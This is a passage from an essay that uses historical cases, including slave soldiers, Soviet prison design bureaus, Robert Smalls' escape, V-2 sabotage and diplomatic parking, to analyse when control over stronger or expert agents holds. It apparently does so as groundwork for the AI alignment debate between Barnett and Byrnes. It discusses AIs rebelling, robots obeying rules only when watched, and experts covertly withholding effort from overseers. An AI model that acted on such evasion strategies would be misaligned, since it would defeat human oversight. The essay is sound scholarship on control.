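Training also gave the soldiers better outside options. A ten-year-old boy from the steppe had no alternatives in Egypt, but any prince could use a trained cavalryman. When Aybak had a leading mamluk commander killed in 1254, hundreds of the commander's comrades fled to Syria and found work with rival rulers there.

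The Janissaries' dependence on the sultan weakened more gradually, as they married, had sons and opened shops. These ties to society gave them an income that the sultan did not control and allies among the city's craftsmen. The ties might also have made them less dangerous, since people with families and businesses have something to lose in a civil war. But such ties seem to restrain soldiers only if the rest of society wants them restrained.

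### Did slave soldiers shorten reigns?

Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, compared how long rulers lasted in Western Europe and the Islamic world before 1500. Reigns were of similar length in the eighth century, but after that Christian kings came to last longer than Muslim sultans. From 1250 to 1517, for example, Egypt had about fifty sultans, who averaged five or six years each, while England had thirteen kings, who averaged about twenty.

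Blaydes and Chaney attribute the difference to how rulers recruited their armies. European kings relied on landholders who brought their own men, so the kings had to bargain with them and accept limits on royal power. Sultans with imported slave soldiers could ignore local notables, who therefore never became strong enough to limit the sultans' power. In Kokkonen and Sundell's summary, giving nobles more privileges makes rule more stable because they then have more to lose from a rebellion.

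Blaydes and Chaney's *Online Appendix for "The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise"* presents a formal model in which the military controls some share of the land whatever the ruler does. An invented example shows why that share could matter. Suppose a kingdom produces 100 a year and has ten commanders. If they own nothing and the ruler pays each of them 2, he keeps 80. A commander who seizes the throne has 82, and one who fails loses his 2. Leaving aside the risk to his life, rebelling is worthwhile if his chance of success is above about 2%. If each commander instead holds land that yields 6 a year and that the ruler cannot take, the throne is worth only 40. A successful rebel has 46 and a failed one loses 6, so he needs a chance above 13%.

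But land also gives a lord the men and money to rebel. The historian Marc Bloch, whom Kokkonen and Sundell quote, wrote that when a vassal thought of going to war, the first enemy who came to mind was his own lord. Many historians doubt that "feudalism" describes a single system. Susan Reynolds argued in 1994 that the usual picture of fiefs and vassals owes more to later lawyers than to medieval practice. *Feudalism as a contested concept* uses the Blaydes and Chaney article, one of its author's favourites, to illustrate how hard it is to connect social scientists with historians.

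Kokkonen and Sundell tested part of the argument within Europe. Monarchs faced about half the risk of deposition in states with a parliament as in states without one. The difference disappeared when they compared periods with and without a parliament in the same state, so parliaments may have been more common in states that were stable for other reasons. The test is imprecise because it records only whether a parliament met at least once in a century. It also concerns parliaments rather than how rulers raised armies.

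The rule of succession did better in the same data.

| Succession rule | Monarchs | Share that domestic opponents deposed | Average reign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son inherits | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years |
| Brothers inherit before sons | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years |

Without a known heir, nobles start preparing for a struggle before the king dies. An heir of about the king's age has a reason to seize power early, since he may die before the king does. An eldest son avoids both problems because everyone knows he is the heir and he is young enough to wait. Even within the same state, the risk of deposition was 66% to 79% lower under inheritance by the eldest son than under election. The Mamluks had no succession rule that their commanders reliably respected, so every strong commander was a possible sultan. This could explain much of Egypt's instability, but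 not the start of the divergence in reign lengths. Blaydes and Chaney note that inheritance by the eldest son became widespread only in the twelfth century, long after European reigns had begun to lengthen.

In *Blood Is Thicker than Water*, Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021) found that relatives protected European monarchs against challenges from elites. A mamluk who became sultan was a weaker ruler because he had usually arrived in Egypt alone and had few relatives there. That isolation had been meant to make him a safe servant.

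Evidence from China also counts against the feudal explanation. Wang (2018), in *Sons and Lovers*, studied more than 1,000 monarchs between 1000 and 1800 and found that Chinese rulers stayed in power longer than European ones, although Chinese emperors did not depend on a feudal nobility. Having more male heirs reduced palace coups, so many sons need not endanger a throne, and a sultan's large harem is not by itself a good explanation for short reigns.

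Instability may also have led states to adopt slave armies, rather than the other way around, because a ruler who already distrusts the local nobles has the strongest reason to buy foreign soldiers. Short reigns can also occur where others are able to limit the ruler's power. The historian Baki Tezcan argues that the Janissaries who deposed sultans in the seventeenth century were limiting royal power, much as the English Parliament did when it fought Charles I.

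The early Ottomans are the hardest case for anyone who blames short reigns on slave soldiers alone. The eight sultans from Murad I, whose reign began in 1362, to Suleiman, who died in 1566, ruled for about 25 years on average, longer than the English kings did. But most of their soldiers were provincial cavalrymen, who lived on grants of land revenue and far outnumbered the Janissaries, the slave infantry in the capital. In the decades after Suleiman's death, as firearms spread, the cavalry declined and the Janissaries grew in number. Between 1603 and 1703, soldiers helped depose five of the nine sultans.

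## Specialists made to work by force

The sultans tried to make their slave soldiers loyal. Other masters have relied on the skills of prisoners or slaves who had good reason to want those masters to fail. These captives were stronger only in knowledge, since their masters had the guns. But a guard who knows nothing about aircraft cannot tell whether a prisoner is designing a good one, so guns alone do not explain why such prisoners did useful work.

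### Pain and reward

Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, built an economic model of when masters drive unfree workers with pain and when they reward them. In his model, all work requires effort and care, but the proportions vary by job. Digging a ditch takes mostly effort, and an overseer can see at once who has stopped. Tending a vine takes mostly care, and a resentful slave can ruin it with a bad cut that nobody notices until the next season. Pain extracts effort well but care badly, because frightened or angry people are clumsy at delicate work and a worker who hates his master may do damage on purpose. Masters therefore use pain where effort matters most, and offer money, better treatment or eventual freedom where care does.

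At the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the rock were all free. Fenoaltea estimated that an average slave in the American South worked with about $200 of property that he could damage through spite or carelessness, a quarter of the slave's price. On a Roman vineyard, the improvements to the land were worth about as much per worker as the slave himself. The Roman writer Columella wanted overseers who could manage without cruelty. Masters in Rome and the Atlantic world more often freed slaves whose work was hard to observe. Fenoaltea designed the model to explain patterns like these, so they are only a weak test of it.

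A small calculation, which is not Fenoaltea's, shows why harsher punishment may not protect careful work. Suppose that a prisoner gets satisfaction worth 10 from spoiling a part, and that a threatened punishment of size P makes him hate his captors enough to add another 0.1 × P. If d is the chance that they catch him, he leaves the part alone when

d × P ≥ 10 + 0.1 × P.

For work in a ditch, d might be 0.9, and a punishment of 12.5 is enough. If d is 0.2, the punishment must be 100. If d is 0.05, no punishment is enough, because a harsher one adds more to his hatred than to his fear.

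Now suppose that the captors make no threats but promise to free him if the aircraft passes its trials. Freedom is worth 300 to him, and a spoiled part cuts the chance of success by ten percentage points. Spoiling the part then lowers his expected gain by 30, even if nobody catches him. This incentive works even if the captors don't understand the aircraft, as long as they can tell whether it flies.

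### The Soviet prison design bureaus

From about 1930 until the 1950s, the Soviet secret police made imprisoned specialists work in laboratories that prisoners called sharashkas. A 1930 order, quoted by WordDisk, told officials to use "engineers-wreckers" (specialists whom the state had accused of sabotage) on police premises to "eliminate the consequences of wrecking". In an article on the sharashkas in the journal Kritika (2015), the historian Asif Siddiqi writes that forced labour looked so cheap that the police even arrested people, such as geologists, because the camps could use their skills.

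One of the first prisoners, the aircraft designer Nikolai Polikarpov, was under a death sentence when he began work on a fighter in late 1929. It flew the following April, and he received an amnesty in 1931. The police jailed Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading designer of large aircraft, in October 1937 and arrested Sergei Korolev, a rocket engineer, the next June. They beat Korolev and sent him to a gold mine in Kolyma, in the far north-east, where he lost many of his teeth to scurvy. In 1940 they moved him to the Moscow prison bureau where Tupolev was designing a bomber.

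Korolev therefore knew what the alternative to the bureau was, and others could guess. Lateral Magazine's *Science in the Sharashki* describes specialists in Moscow's Lubyanka prison in late 1937 who expected hard labour in Siberia at best. A police order of August 1937 also allowed for sending the wives of convicted "traitors" to camps for five to eight years.

Inside the bureau, life was much better than in a camp. According to a HistoryNet review of a book about Tupolev, prisoners had cigarettes and were fairly well fed and clothed, and the police and Communist Party members who watched them knew nothing about aviation. The prisoners never knew when or whether they would go free, though most eventually did. Leonid Kerber, an engineer in the same bureau, recalled that Korolev expected the police to shoot them all without an obituary.

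The prisoners had reason to think that a good aircraft would help them get released. Vladimir Petlyakov, who led another team in the bureau, went free in 1940 after his prototype flew well, and factories built more than 11,000 of the dive-bomber developed from it. Tupolev's bomber first flew in January 1941, and he was free by the end of July. But Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in June, so his release may have owed as much to the war as to the bomber.

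This fits Fenoaltea's model fairly well. The captors used privileges and hope to motivate work that needed care, and test pilots could check the result. The threat of pain remained, because a prisoner who lost his place in the bureau could go back to a camp. The contrast with medicine also supports the model. *Medical Research in Stalin's Gulag* (2016) draws on declassified archives to describe laboratories inside the camps, where scientists had to produce work agreeable to their administrators, which distorted the science. An administrator who cannot test a medical finding the way pilots test a bomber can reward only the findings he likes.

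The engineers may not have rejected the aims they served. They had good reason to hate the secret police, but many had spent their careers building Soviet aviation and wanted it to succeed. In July 1940, Korolev wrote to Stalin from prison asking to go on developing rocket aircraft for the country's defence. A prisoner in his position would write that whether or not he meant it, but Korolev worked on Soviet rockets for two decades after his release in 1944. Engineers also take pride in a machine that works, whoever owns it. After Germany invaded in June 1941, a better bomber would help protect the prisoners' own families.

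Prisoners at another sharashka, which worked on secret telephones, differed more openly in their views of the regime. Lev Kopelev, who remained a convinced communist in prison, willingly helped the police identify the voice of a man who had phoned the American embassy about Soviet spies. His friend Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, the future novelist, despised the regime and fell out with his superiors, who sent him to a labour camp in 1950. Since the bureaus could send away prisoners like Solzhenitsyn, those who stayed probably shared more of the state's goals than the average prisoner. The sharashkas are therefore good evidence that frightened people can do excellent work, but weaker evidence that they will do it for a cause they oppose.

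### Robert Smalls and the *Planter*

Robert Smalls had no such attachment to the Confederacy, the slaveholding states that fought the American Civil War against the Union. Born into slavery in South Carolina in 1839, he had worked on the Charleston waterfront since his youth. His owner let him find his own jobs and keep the wages left after he paid the owner a fixed monthly sum. Fenoaltea's model predicts this kind of reward for skilled urban work. According to Navy Times' *Meet the unstoppable Mr Smalls* (2019), he had agreed to buy his wife Hannah and their daughter from their owner for $800, but the war broke out before he could pay.

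In the autumn of 1861 Robert Smalls became the wheelman of the *Planter*, a steamer that carried troops, guns and dispatches for the Confederate army. According to HistoryNet, a white man in his job would have been called the pilot. He knew the channels of Charleston harbour and the signals required at each checkpoint. He also knew where the underwater mines were, because he had helped place them (*Robert Smalls*, Essential Civil War Curriculum). The ship's three white officers relied on this knowledge every day and trusted him. According to *Robert Smalls Pt. 2*, a local history from Beaufort, he "appeared content".

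Several things had kept him from escaping. Hannah and the children were in the city, and he would lose them if he fled alone. Confederate guns covered the way out of the harbour. Until late 1861 there was nowhere nearby to take the ship, and under federal law even the free states had to return people who escaped from slavery.

The war changed the last of these. In November 1861 the Union navy captured Port Royal, about fifty miles down the coast, and its ships were blockading Charleston, seven miles from the *Planter* and in plain sight of it. In March 1862 Congress forbade Union officers to return people who had escaped. Smalls began to plan in April. He now had an outside option good enough to be worth a large risk. Nothing suggests that he had become less loyal that spring, since he had probably never been loyal.

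On the night of 12 May the white officers went ashore to sleep, against regulations. Before dawn, Smalls and most of the enslaved crew took the ship and picked up their families. They steamed past five Confederate batteries, giving the correct signals, according to the South Carolina African American History Calendar's *CSS Planter*. The captain of the Union ship *Onward* was about to open fire when the crew lowered the Confederate flag and raised a white one.

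Smalls had told Hannah that he expected the Confederates to shoot him if they caught him. The threat did not stop him, partly because the people on board had already decided to accept death. According to Hagley, a museum and library in Delaware, they planned to fight any Confederate attack with the ship's two cannons and then sink the ship with everyone aboard. Their masters had no harsher penalty for people who would rather die than go back. They had also taken their families with them, so the Confederates had no hostages.

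Smalls's skill had been useful to the Confederates, and he now used it against them. Emerging Civil War's *Robert Smalls and the Daring Capture of “Planter”* (2022), citing a newspaper interview, reports that he told Union officers that only one of the seven Confederate steamers in the harbour was armed. American Battlefield Trust's *Robert Smalls* says his knowledge of the defences led to the capture of Coles Island a week later. The Union navy employed him as a pilot, so within weeks he had done expert work for both sides, though he had consented only to work for the Union.

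Fenoaltea's model explains why Smalls was given trust and some pay rather than whipped, but it is less useful for explaining why he left, because it mainly concerns how well people work while they stay. *Choice of slavery institutions in Ancient Greece* (2023) combines the distinction between effort and care with the chance that slaves would run away or revolt and the cost of guarding them. This fits Smalls better, because the freedom of movement that let him do careful work also made him harder to guard. The officers could have guarded him by sleeping aboard every night, but on 12 May they decided that was too much trouble.

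One famous escape doesn't prove that an outside option usually matters this much. But several hundred thousand enslaved people reached Union lines during the Civil War, far more than had escaped to the North in any earlier period of the same length. Most left when the Union army came near, which suggests that many had been waiting for somewhere to go.

### Rockets at Mittelbau-Dora

The prisoners who built German rockets had no friendly fleet nearby. After British bombers hit the rocket centre at Peenemünde in August 1943, the German government moved production of the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, into tunnels near Nordhausen. The SS, which ran the concentration camps, supplied prisoners from Buchenwald and held them in a new camp called Dora, later the centre of the Mittelbau complex. About 60,000 people passed through the complex and about 20,000 of them died, most from hunger,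 disease, exhaustion and violence.

Most of these prisoners were labourers with no special knowledge, but the factory also needed electricians, welders and people who could test control equipment. In a letter of August 1944, Wernher von Braun, the technical head of the rocket programme, described going to Buchenwald to look for qualified prisoners. He also offered a place in his own laboratory to Charles Sadron, a French physics professor whom he met in the tunnels. Sadron refused, and later wrote that accepting had been out of the question. He rejected the cause, and the prospect of better conditions did not persuade him to help willingly, though he still had to work in the factory.

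Fenoaltea's model seems to predict that a factory run by terror would build rockets very badly, since a single faulty joint can destroy a V-2. The first rockets to leave the tunnels did have so many defects that they needed extensive repairs, but from September 1944 the factory delivered more than 600 a month. The managers had made it easier to check whether work was done carefully. They divided assembly into small, repeated tasks supervised by German foremen, and inspectors tested components and finished rockets before dispatch. This raised d in the calculation above for each task until threats were enough to deter much of the damage.

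The SS also rewarded good work with coupons that prisoners could spend in a canteen. In June 1944 the management told German employees to stop beating prisoners and to leave punishment to the SS. Prisoners on the assembly line were more likely to survive than those who dug tunnels, partly because trained workers were harder to replace. Fenoaltea's model predicts differences in this direction, but they were small compared with the terror.

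French survivors and others later described urinating on electrical parts, making weak welds and leaving screws loose. The SS used guards, informers and prisoners it had put in charge of others to look for sabotage, and civilian supervisors reported suspects. The SS hanged prisoners in front of the others, sometimes a dozen at once from a crane in the tunnels. A commonly cited count is about 350 hangings, around 200 of them for alleged sabotage.

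The hangings are well documented, partly through two postwar trials, but it is much harder to know how many of the victims had sabotaged anything. The SS treated a hungry prisoner as a saboteur for cutting a belt or making a spoon from factory scraps, and it extracted confessions by torture. Survivors gave many believable accounts of real sabotage, but mostly in retrospect, and they had good reason to be proud of having resisted. Evidence that prisoners loosened some screws also does little to establish how many rockets failed as a result.

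Sabotage probably added to the V-2's failures, but nobody can say whether it ruined one rocket in a hundred or one in ten, partly because an explosion caused by a bad weld usually destroyed the evidence. Many V-2s broke up in the air during tests in 1944, but engineers reduced these failures by strengthening the body, so the design caused some of them. Rockets also deteriorated in storage, and crews had better results when they fired them soon after delivery.

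### What coercion needed in order to work

Coercion got valuable expert work out of people who did not share their masters' goals. Smalls steered the *Planter* well for months, and prisoners who wanted Germany to lose built thousands of working missiles. The sharashkas are weaker evidence because their prisoners were patriotic. In each case, though, the master had to arrange a great deal besides the threat.

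The master needed guards who would carry out the threat. The Soviet guards had reason to be afraid themselves, since Stalin had one former head of the secret police shot in 1938 and the next in 1940. At Dora, SS men risked punishment for helping prisoners, and many also believed in the cause. A master could therefore share no values with the expert but still share them with some of the guards.

The master also had to keep the specialist's alternatives to working for him bad. Stalin's police could do this because they controlled both the bureau where specialists worked and the mine in Kolyma where they could be sent instead. The Confederates lost this ability once Union ships arrived. Holding a man's family also makes any life he could have elsewhere worse. These measures restrain someone who can leave only by crossing territory the master controls and who cares what happens to the people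 he would leave behind.

The historical record probably makes coercion look more successful than it was. Guards wrote down the sabotage they detected, but a prisoner who secretly worked at half his ability left no trace unless he lived to describe it. The Soviet files also overstate sabotage, because the police accused thousands of engineers of wrecking that never happened. Neither kind of record shows how often an engineer thought of a better design and kept it to himself. That would have been the safest form of resistance for an expert, because an overseer had no way to know he was withholding an idea.

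Even prisoners who worked honestly may have done worse work under guard than they would have done in freedom. The police shot Georgy Langemak, one of Korolev's most gifted colleagues, in January 1938, and Korolev nearly died in Kolyma before anyone put him back to work on aircraft. His greatest achievements, the R-7 missile and the Sputnik satellite it launched in 1957, came more than a decade after his release.

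## Norms or incentives: what the human cases have in common

The table compares the cases. Control worked in some and failed in others, and none had all four restraints at full strength. The slave soldiers and the forced specialists have two rows each because the results of control varied within each group. In the column for the lack of an outside option, "strong" means that the stronger party had almost nowhere else to go.

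| Case | Shared norms | Sanctions | Dependence | Lack of an outside option | How control fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives running other people's companies | Strong in some, weak in others | Strong against open theft, weak against hidden fraud | Strong | Weak | Good enough that shareholders keep investing, despite much undetected fraud |
| Experts whose clients cannot judge the work | Strong in some, weak in others | Weak | Weak | Weak | Mostly useful service, with regular overcharging and unneeded treatment |
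| Generals in countries without recent coups | Strong | Strong as long as other soldiers obey | Strong, since armies need civilians' work | Weak | Very good |
| Slave soldiers under the master who bought them | Strong towards him, absent towards his office | Weak | Strong | Strong | Often good |
| The same soldiers under his heir | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Poor |
| Prisoners in the Soviet design bureaus and at Dora | Strong in some Soviet engineers, absent at Dora | Strong | Strong | Strong | Useful work, with some sabotage and an unknown amount of withheld effort |
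| Robert Smalls, once Union ships were near | Absent | Strong | Weak | Weak | Failed |

These marks are judgements, and those for shared norms are the least certain. For executives, experts and generals, the shared-norms marks rest largely on the good behaviour that the norms are supposed to explain. The marks for Smalls and the Dora prisoners are firmer because these people had obvious reasons to hate their masters. Regents don't fit a single row, because William Marshal and Richard III held much the same position but Richard could become king himself.

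None of the other columns predicts the last one by itself. The Dora prisoners shared no norms with the SS and still built rockets. Experts face weak sanctions and can find other clients, yet many do honest work.

When the stronger party had no norms in the weaker party's favour, control lasted only while someone else with more force was willing to use it. The guards at Dora had guns, and a dishonest executive faces police officers she cannot outfight. The mamluks and Janissaries were the strongest force near the palace, so once their loyalty ended, nobody was left to punish them. Whether human institutions depend on shared norms is therefore mostly a question about the enforcers.

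### Byrnes and Barnett

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024), Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, proposed giving AI systems legal rights, such as the right to own property, so that they would have less reason to rebel. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces social behaviour, argued with him in the comments in December 2024. Byrnes thought Barnett had misunderstood why human institutions work, and developed his argument a year later in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Byrnes, 2025).

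Byrnes asks what it would take to build a state on the assumption that anyone might be a thief and any group might be plotting against the rest. People with access to weapons could abolish their own taxes and raise everyone else's, and those who count the votes could sell the result. Every safeguard needs someone to run it, and that person could be part of the plot. Some cryptocurrency projects have tried to run organisations this way, using cryptographic rules instead of trust, and Byrnes thinks they have achieved little outside their own networks.

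Real institutions are much less secure than that. Byrnes argues that they survive because almost everyone wants to follow norms and to punish people who break them, even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. He calls the drive behind this "Approval Reward".

In his account, the brain learns from built-in rewards, such as food when hungry, and one of these rewards comes from other people's feelings about us. A woman feels good when a friend is pleased with her and bad when the friend is disgusted. She feels the same thing more weakly when she only imagines what the friend would think, so she can be proud of returning a lost wallet even if nobody finds out. The effect is strongest when the other person is someone she likes or admires.

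Most training by reward would not produce this. Suppose an owner secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices his robot following a rule. Byrnes expects that the robot will come to want its owner to notice it following the rule, which gives it no reason to follow the rule when he is away. Approval Reward works in private because it responds to a person's own thoughts, which she can't hide from herself.

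Byrnes attributes the drive to small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, but this is conjecture, and nobody has identified the cells yet. The drive also explains obedience to norms more easily than punishment. Someone who attacks liars can show her honest friends that she is on their side, but only if people already treat anger as a sign of what a person values.

Byrnes says that something like 99% of people have this motivation and that the rest are "sociopaths and similar". The figure is a rough claim, not a measurement, and it concerns motives, so it doesn't imply that 99% of people behave well. Most of the sellers in the laboratory repair market cheated at least once, though nearly all of them may have cared what their friends thought of them.

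Barnett argues, more simply, that people rarely plan theft or fraud because these usually fail. Societies have developed rules and customs that punish such behaviour, so cheats lose more than they gain. If cheating reliably worked, others would copy the successful cheats until deception became normal. His example is students who use ChatGPT to do their schoolwork. He suggests that many of them think it is wrong but do it because it works, and he expects schools to respond by changing the rules, for instance by making students write under supervision.

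Barnett also thinks that Byrnes has the history backwards. He argues that people adopted contracts and property because these institutions helped them cooperate. In his view, respect for the institutions was not inborn, and people only later came to feel personally that breaking a contract was wrong. He concludes that rational AI systems facing similar problems would adopt similar motives, since no special feature of human biology produced these motives in people.

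### Their best replies

Byrnes's best reply is that Barnett has explained where norms come from but not why people care about them. A norm's content can be entirely cultural even if the wish to follow whatever norms one's friends admire is inborn. Culture taught medieval knights and modern accountants very different rules, and Approval Reward could have made both proud of following them.

Byrnes also denies that people refrain from crime because they have calculated that it would leave them worse off. "I just don't consider them in the first place," he wrote of theft, murder and flagrant dishonesty, and he guessed that the same was true of Barnett. Both had spent months studying AI, but neither had spent months looking for safe ways to steal. Byrnes suspects that they would find some if they did. He described a former boss, whom he considers a sociopath, who rose to run research at a large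 American university by lying and taking credit for other people's work.

One successful liar proves little, but the evidence on corporate fraud somewhat supports Byrnes. If only about a third of corporate frauds are detected, many antisocial strategies work, at least for a while. Barnett's theory then predicts that executives will imitate the cheats until fraud is normal or the rules change. But roughly nine in ten large firms seem to avoid fraud each year. These firms, like any honest majority, may simply have had worse opportunities to cheat.

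Barnett's strongest reply concerns the ChatGPT example. Students have presumably not lost their Approval Reward since 2022, but once cheating became easy and hard to detect, a great many of them cheated. If an established norm collapsed so quickly while the drive remained, the drive cannot be the main reason students had followed the norm. Byrnes could answer that students care more about the approval of other students than of teachers, and that a student whose friends all use ChatGPT loses nobody's respect by using it. This is plausible but makes his theory harder to test, because he can explain both obedience and disobedience by choosing whose approval mattered.

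Psychologists have a version of the same dispute. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes says the prevailing view is that humans genetically inherit mental mechanisms for handling rules, and proposes an alternative based on cultural evolution. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* offers a way to combine the two positions. It argues that from early in human history, approval worked as a reward and disapproval as a punishment, and that this spread norms from person to person.

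If that is right, Barnett's cultural process requires learners who find approval rewarding, and he cannot assume that AI systems will acquire norms the same way. They might still learn which rules they benefit from following. But N in the condition for obedience is zero for an agent that follows a rule only because it benefits from doing so. Barnett and Byrnes therefore predict the same behavior when cheating is likely to fail, but different behavior when it is nearly certain to succeed.

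### How many honest enforcers does a society need?

Byrnes's argument about enforcers is stronger than his argument about ordinary people. He points out that nation-builders have repeatedly failed to turn a corrupt society into something like Switzerland by giving it a good constitution. If 99% of police officers, judges and tax officials are honest, the honest ones can find and remove the rest. He doubts any institutional design would work if nearly all of them were looking for a bribe.

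A hypothetical example shows how deterrence depends on the share of honest officials. A thief gains 100 if he goes unpunished and loses 200 if the state punishes him, so a one in three chance of punishment is enough to deter him. Punishing him takes a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge, and any of them who is dishonest will let him go for a small bribe. The chance that all three are honest is 97% if 99% of officials are honest, which deters him, but only 12.5% if half are, which doesn't. The state needs about 69% of its officials to be honest to deter him.

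If any one of the three can expose him alone, as a journalist or whistleblower sometimes can, it is enough for 13% of officials to be honest. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the three is honest is about one in three. A better institution can therefore work with far fewer honest people, which supports Barnett. But it still needs some, and someone has to act on what the whistleblower reports.

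However, the example assumes what Byrnes wants to prove, because its dishonest officials fear nobody. A judge with no scruples may refuse the bribe if she expects other judges to jail her for taking it, much as colonels with no scruples stay loyal if each expects the others to stay loyal. The judges on a court could therefore all refuse bribes even if none of them had scruples.

Byrnes replies that the rules must also hold against broad coalitions whose members would all be better off under a new arrangement. If the ten colonels in the earlier example had no scruples and could make a firm agreement, they would all gain by seizing power together. Four colonels known to refuse on principle would be enough to prevent this. Norms therefore matter most when agents are good at coordinating, and a society may need far fewer than 99% of its enforcers to hold them.

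The commenter aogara raised the best counterexample in the exchange. Corporations and states pursue their own interests ruthlessly, but institutions still get them to behave fairly well. Byrnes replied that corporations capture their regulators and hide the harm their products do, and that the people who run them need breathable air like everyone else. The enforcers in this example also still have norms. A ruthless company faces judges and inspectors who are mostly not corrupt, and employees who sometimes report it.

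### Diplomats in New York

Diplomatic parking in New York came close to an ideal test for separating norms from sanctions, in which officials from many countries face the same rule in the same place, first with no penalty and then with one. Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations had immunity from parking fines, so police could ticket their cars but nobody could make them pay.

Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, used city records from November 1997 to November 2005, covering missions from 149 countries and about 1,700 diplomats at the start. By the end of 2002, diplomats had accumulated more than 150,000 unpaid parking tickets and over $18 million in fines. The most common offence was stopping in a loading zone, typically blocking a driveway or business entrance. Nearly nine in ten missions were within a mile of the UN, so diplomats faced similar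 parking problems.

In October 2002, the State Department let the city remove the diplomatic plates of any car with three or more unpaid tickets. The city stripped the plates from vehicles of 30 countries that month. Unpaid violations fell by about 98%.

| Country | Unpaid violations per diplomat per year, before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
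| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Benin | 50.4 | 6.50 |
| Brazil | 30.3 | 0.23 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |

Diplomats from the Scandinavian countries, Canada and Japan had no unpaid violations even before enforcement. Diplomats from countries that surveys rated as more corrupt had more, and this held when Fisman and Miguel accounted for national income, region and officials' pay. The raw correlation was weak, at about 0.18, partly because of countries like Kuwait, which surveys rated as fairly clean but whose diplomats had the worst record of all.

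In the condition for obedience, diplomatic immunity makes the chance of success, q, almost 1 and the sanction, S, zero. Only norms and dependence are left to offset the convenience of a free parking space. An agent with neither would park wherever he liked, so the Scandinavian diplomats' record is some of the best evidence that norms alone can restrain people. A Norwegian diplomat may also have feared his own foreign ministry, which New York's rules did not affect. If so, fear of sanctions at home explains some of the restraint that seems to come from norms.

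The effect of enforcement supports Barnett. Before enforcement began, the average Nigerian diplomat left more than one parking ticket a week unpaid, and afterwards less than one every two years. Nigerian and Scandinavian diplomats then behaved almost alike, although their values had not changed. Fisman and Miguel conclude that enforcement had a larger effect than differences in national norms. However, the records contain only tickets that stayed unpaid for about a hundred days, so some diplomats may have kept parking illegally but started paying their tickets sooner.

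Norms also weakened when nobody enforced them. Diplomats committed more violations the longer they had been in New York, and the increase was especially large for those from countries with little corruption. Barnett would say that they learned the offence went unpunished. Byrnes could say that they had begun to copy colleagues who parked in front of fire hydrants without apparent consequences. On either view, good norms people bring from home may not last where nobody rewards them.

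An earlier version of the study, Fisman and Miguel's *Cultures of Corruption*, has a finding that fits Approval Reward better. Officials from countries where the public viewed the United States less favourably committed significantly more violations. The penalty was zero for everyone, so differences in sanctions cannot explain this. If people care about the approval of those they like, they should park more carefully in a city they like. Such norms protect a weaker party less if the stronger one looks down on it.

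However, the experiment provides little evidence about Byrnes's main concern. The plates came off because the State Department gave permission, city employees did their jobs, and no diplomat could stop them. Enforcement took little effort and was almost completely effective against people who could not threaten the enforcers. Nobody can run the same experiment on an army, which could threaten them.

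### When control reduces effort

The condition for obedience adds sanctions (S) and norms (N) as if raising one did not affect the other. If supervision offends people who would have behaved well anyway, raising S can lower N.

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this with students in Zurich. Each agent had 120 points and could give any number of them to a principal, who received two points for each point given. A selfish agent would give nothing. Before the agent chose, the principal could leave him free or force him to give a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the version of the game. Agents stated in advance how much they would give if left free and if held to the minimum.

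With a minimum of 5, agents gave about 25 points on average when the principal left them free and about 12 when she imposed the minimum. With a minimum of 10, the averages were about 23 and 17.5. Imposing the minimum raised the average only when it was set at 20, from about 17 points to about 25. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. *Distrust* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2004), an earlier version of the paper, reported that most principals chose not to impose the minimum, which suggests that many expected this reaction.

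The effect may be smaller than these numbers suggest. *Hidden Costs of Control* (2010) describes three repetitions of the versions with the lower minimums, with 364 subjects. The repetitions found hidden costs, but mostly small ones, and their results largely conflicted with the original. In another experiment, the hidden cost disappeared when the minimum applied to both parties, which suggests that people may object to one-sided control more than to rules themselves.

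The diplomats committed far fewer violations under enforcement, so they showed no sign of a hidden cost. The two studies are easy to reconcile, because imposing a minimum of 5 points out of 120 insults the agent but rules out very little, while losing the plates made illegal parking impractical. Weak supervision is the more doubtful tool, because it can annoy honest people without stopping dishonest ones. A government that sends commissars to watch its generals, but could not remove one who rebelled, might end up with less control than if it had sent nobody.

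If Barnett is right that norms develop around institutions that work, sanctions should strengthen norms over time. Kosfeld and Falk's result suggests that sanctions can also weaken norms, but it comes from one decision between strangers in a laboratory. It is weak evidence about what happens over a generation, when a rule that people once resented may come to seem ordinary.

### Hume and Hart on equality

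Philosophers have long suspected that rules between people depend on the people being roughly equal in strength. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak in body and mind ever to "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought humans ought to treat these creatures gently but would owe them no justice, and that the creatures could own nothing that humans wanted to take.

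He reasoned that rules of property exist because they are useful to everyone who keeps them. I leave your harvest alone so that you will leave mine alone. If you could never touch my harvest, I would gain nothing from the bargain. In terms of the table, only compassion restrains the stronger party, because it neither depends on the weaker one nor fears it.

Hume wrote that Europeans' great superiority over Native Americans had tempted them to abandon justice and even humanity toward them. He therefore did not think compassion reliably restrained the strong when fear did not. He also thought that men acting together were strong enough to keep women as slaves, but that women could usually break up the alliance by winning over individual men. A weaker group can protect itself this way if the stronger group is divided and some of its members care about the weaker one.

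People do restrain themselves towards those who can't retaliate. Parents look after infants, and many countries punish cruelty to animals. But the infant's parents and the animal's defenders belong to the stronger group, take the side of the weak and can make their resentment felt. These examples therefore don't show how the stronger group would act if all its members were indifferent.

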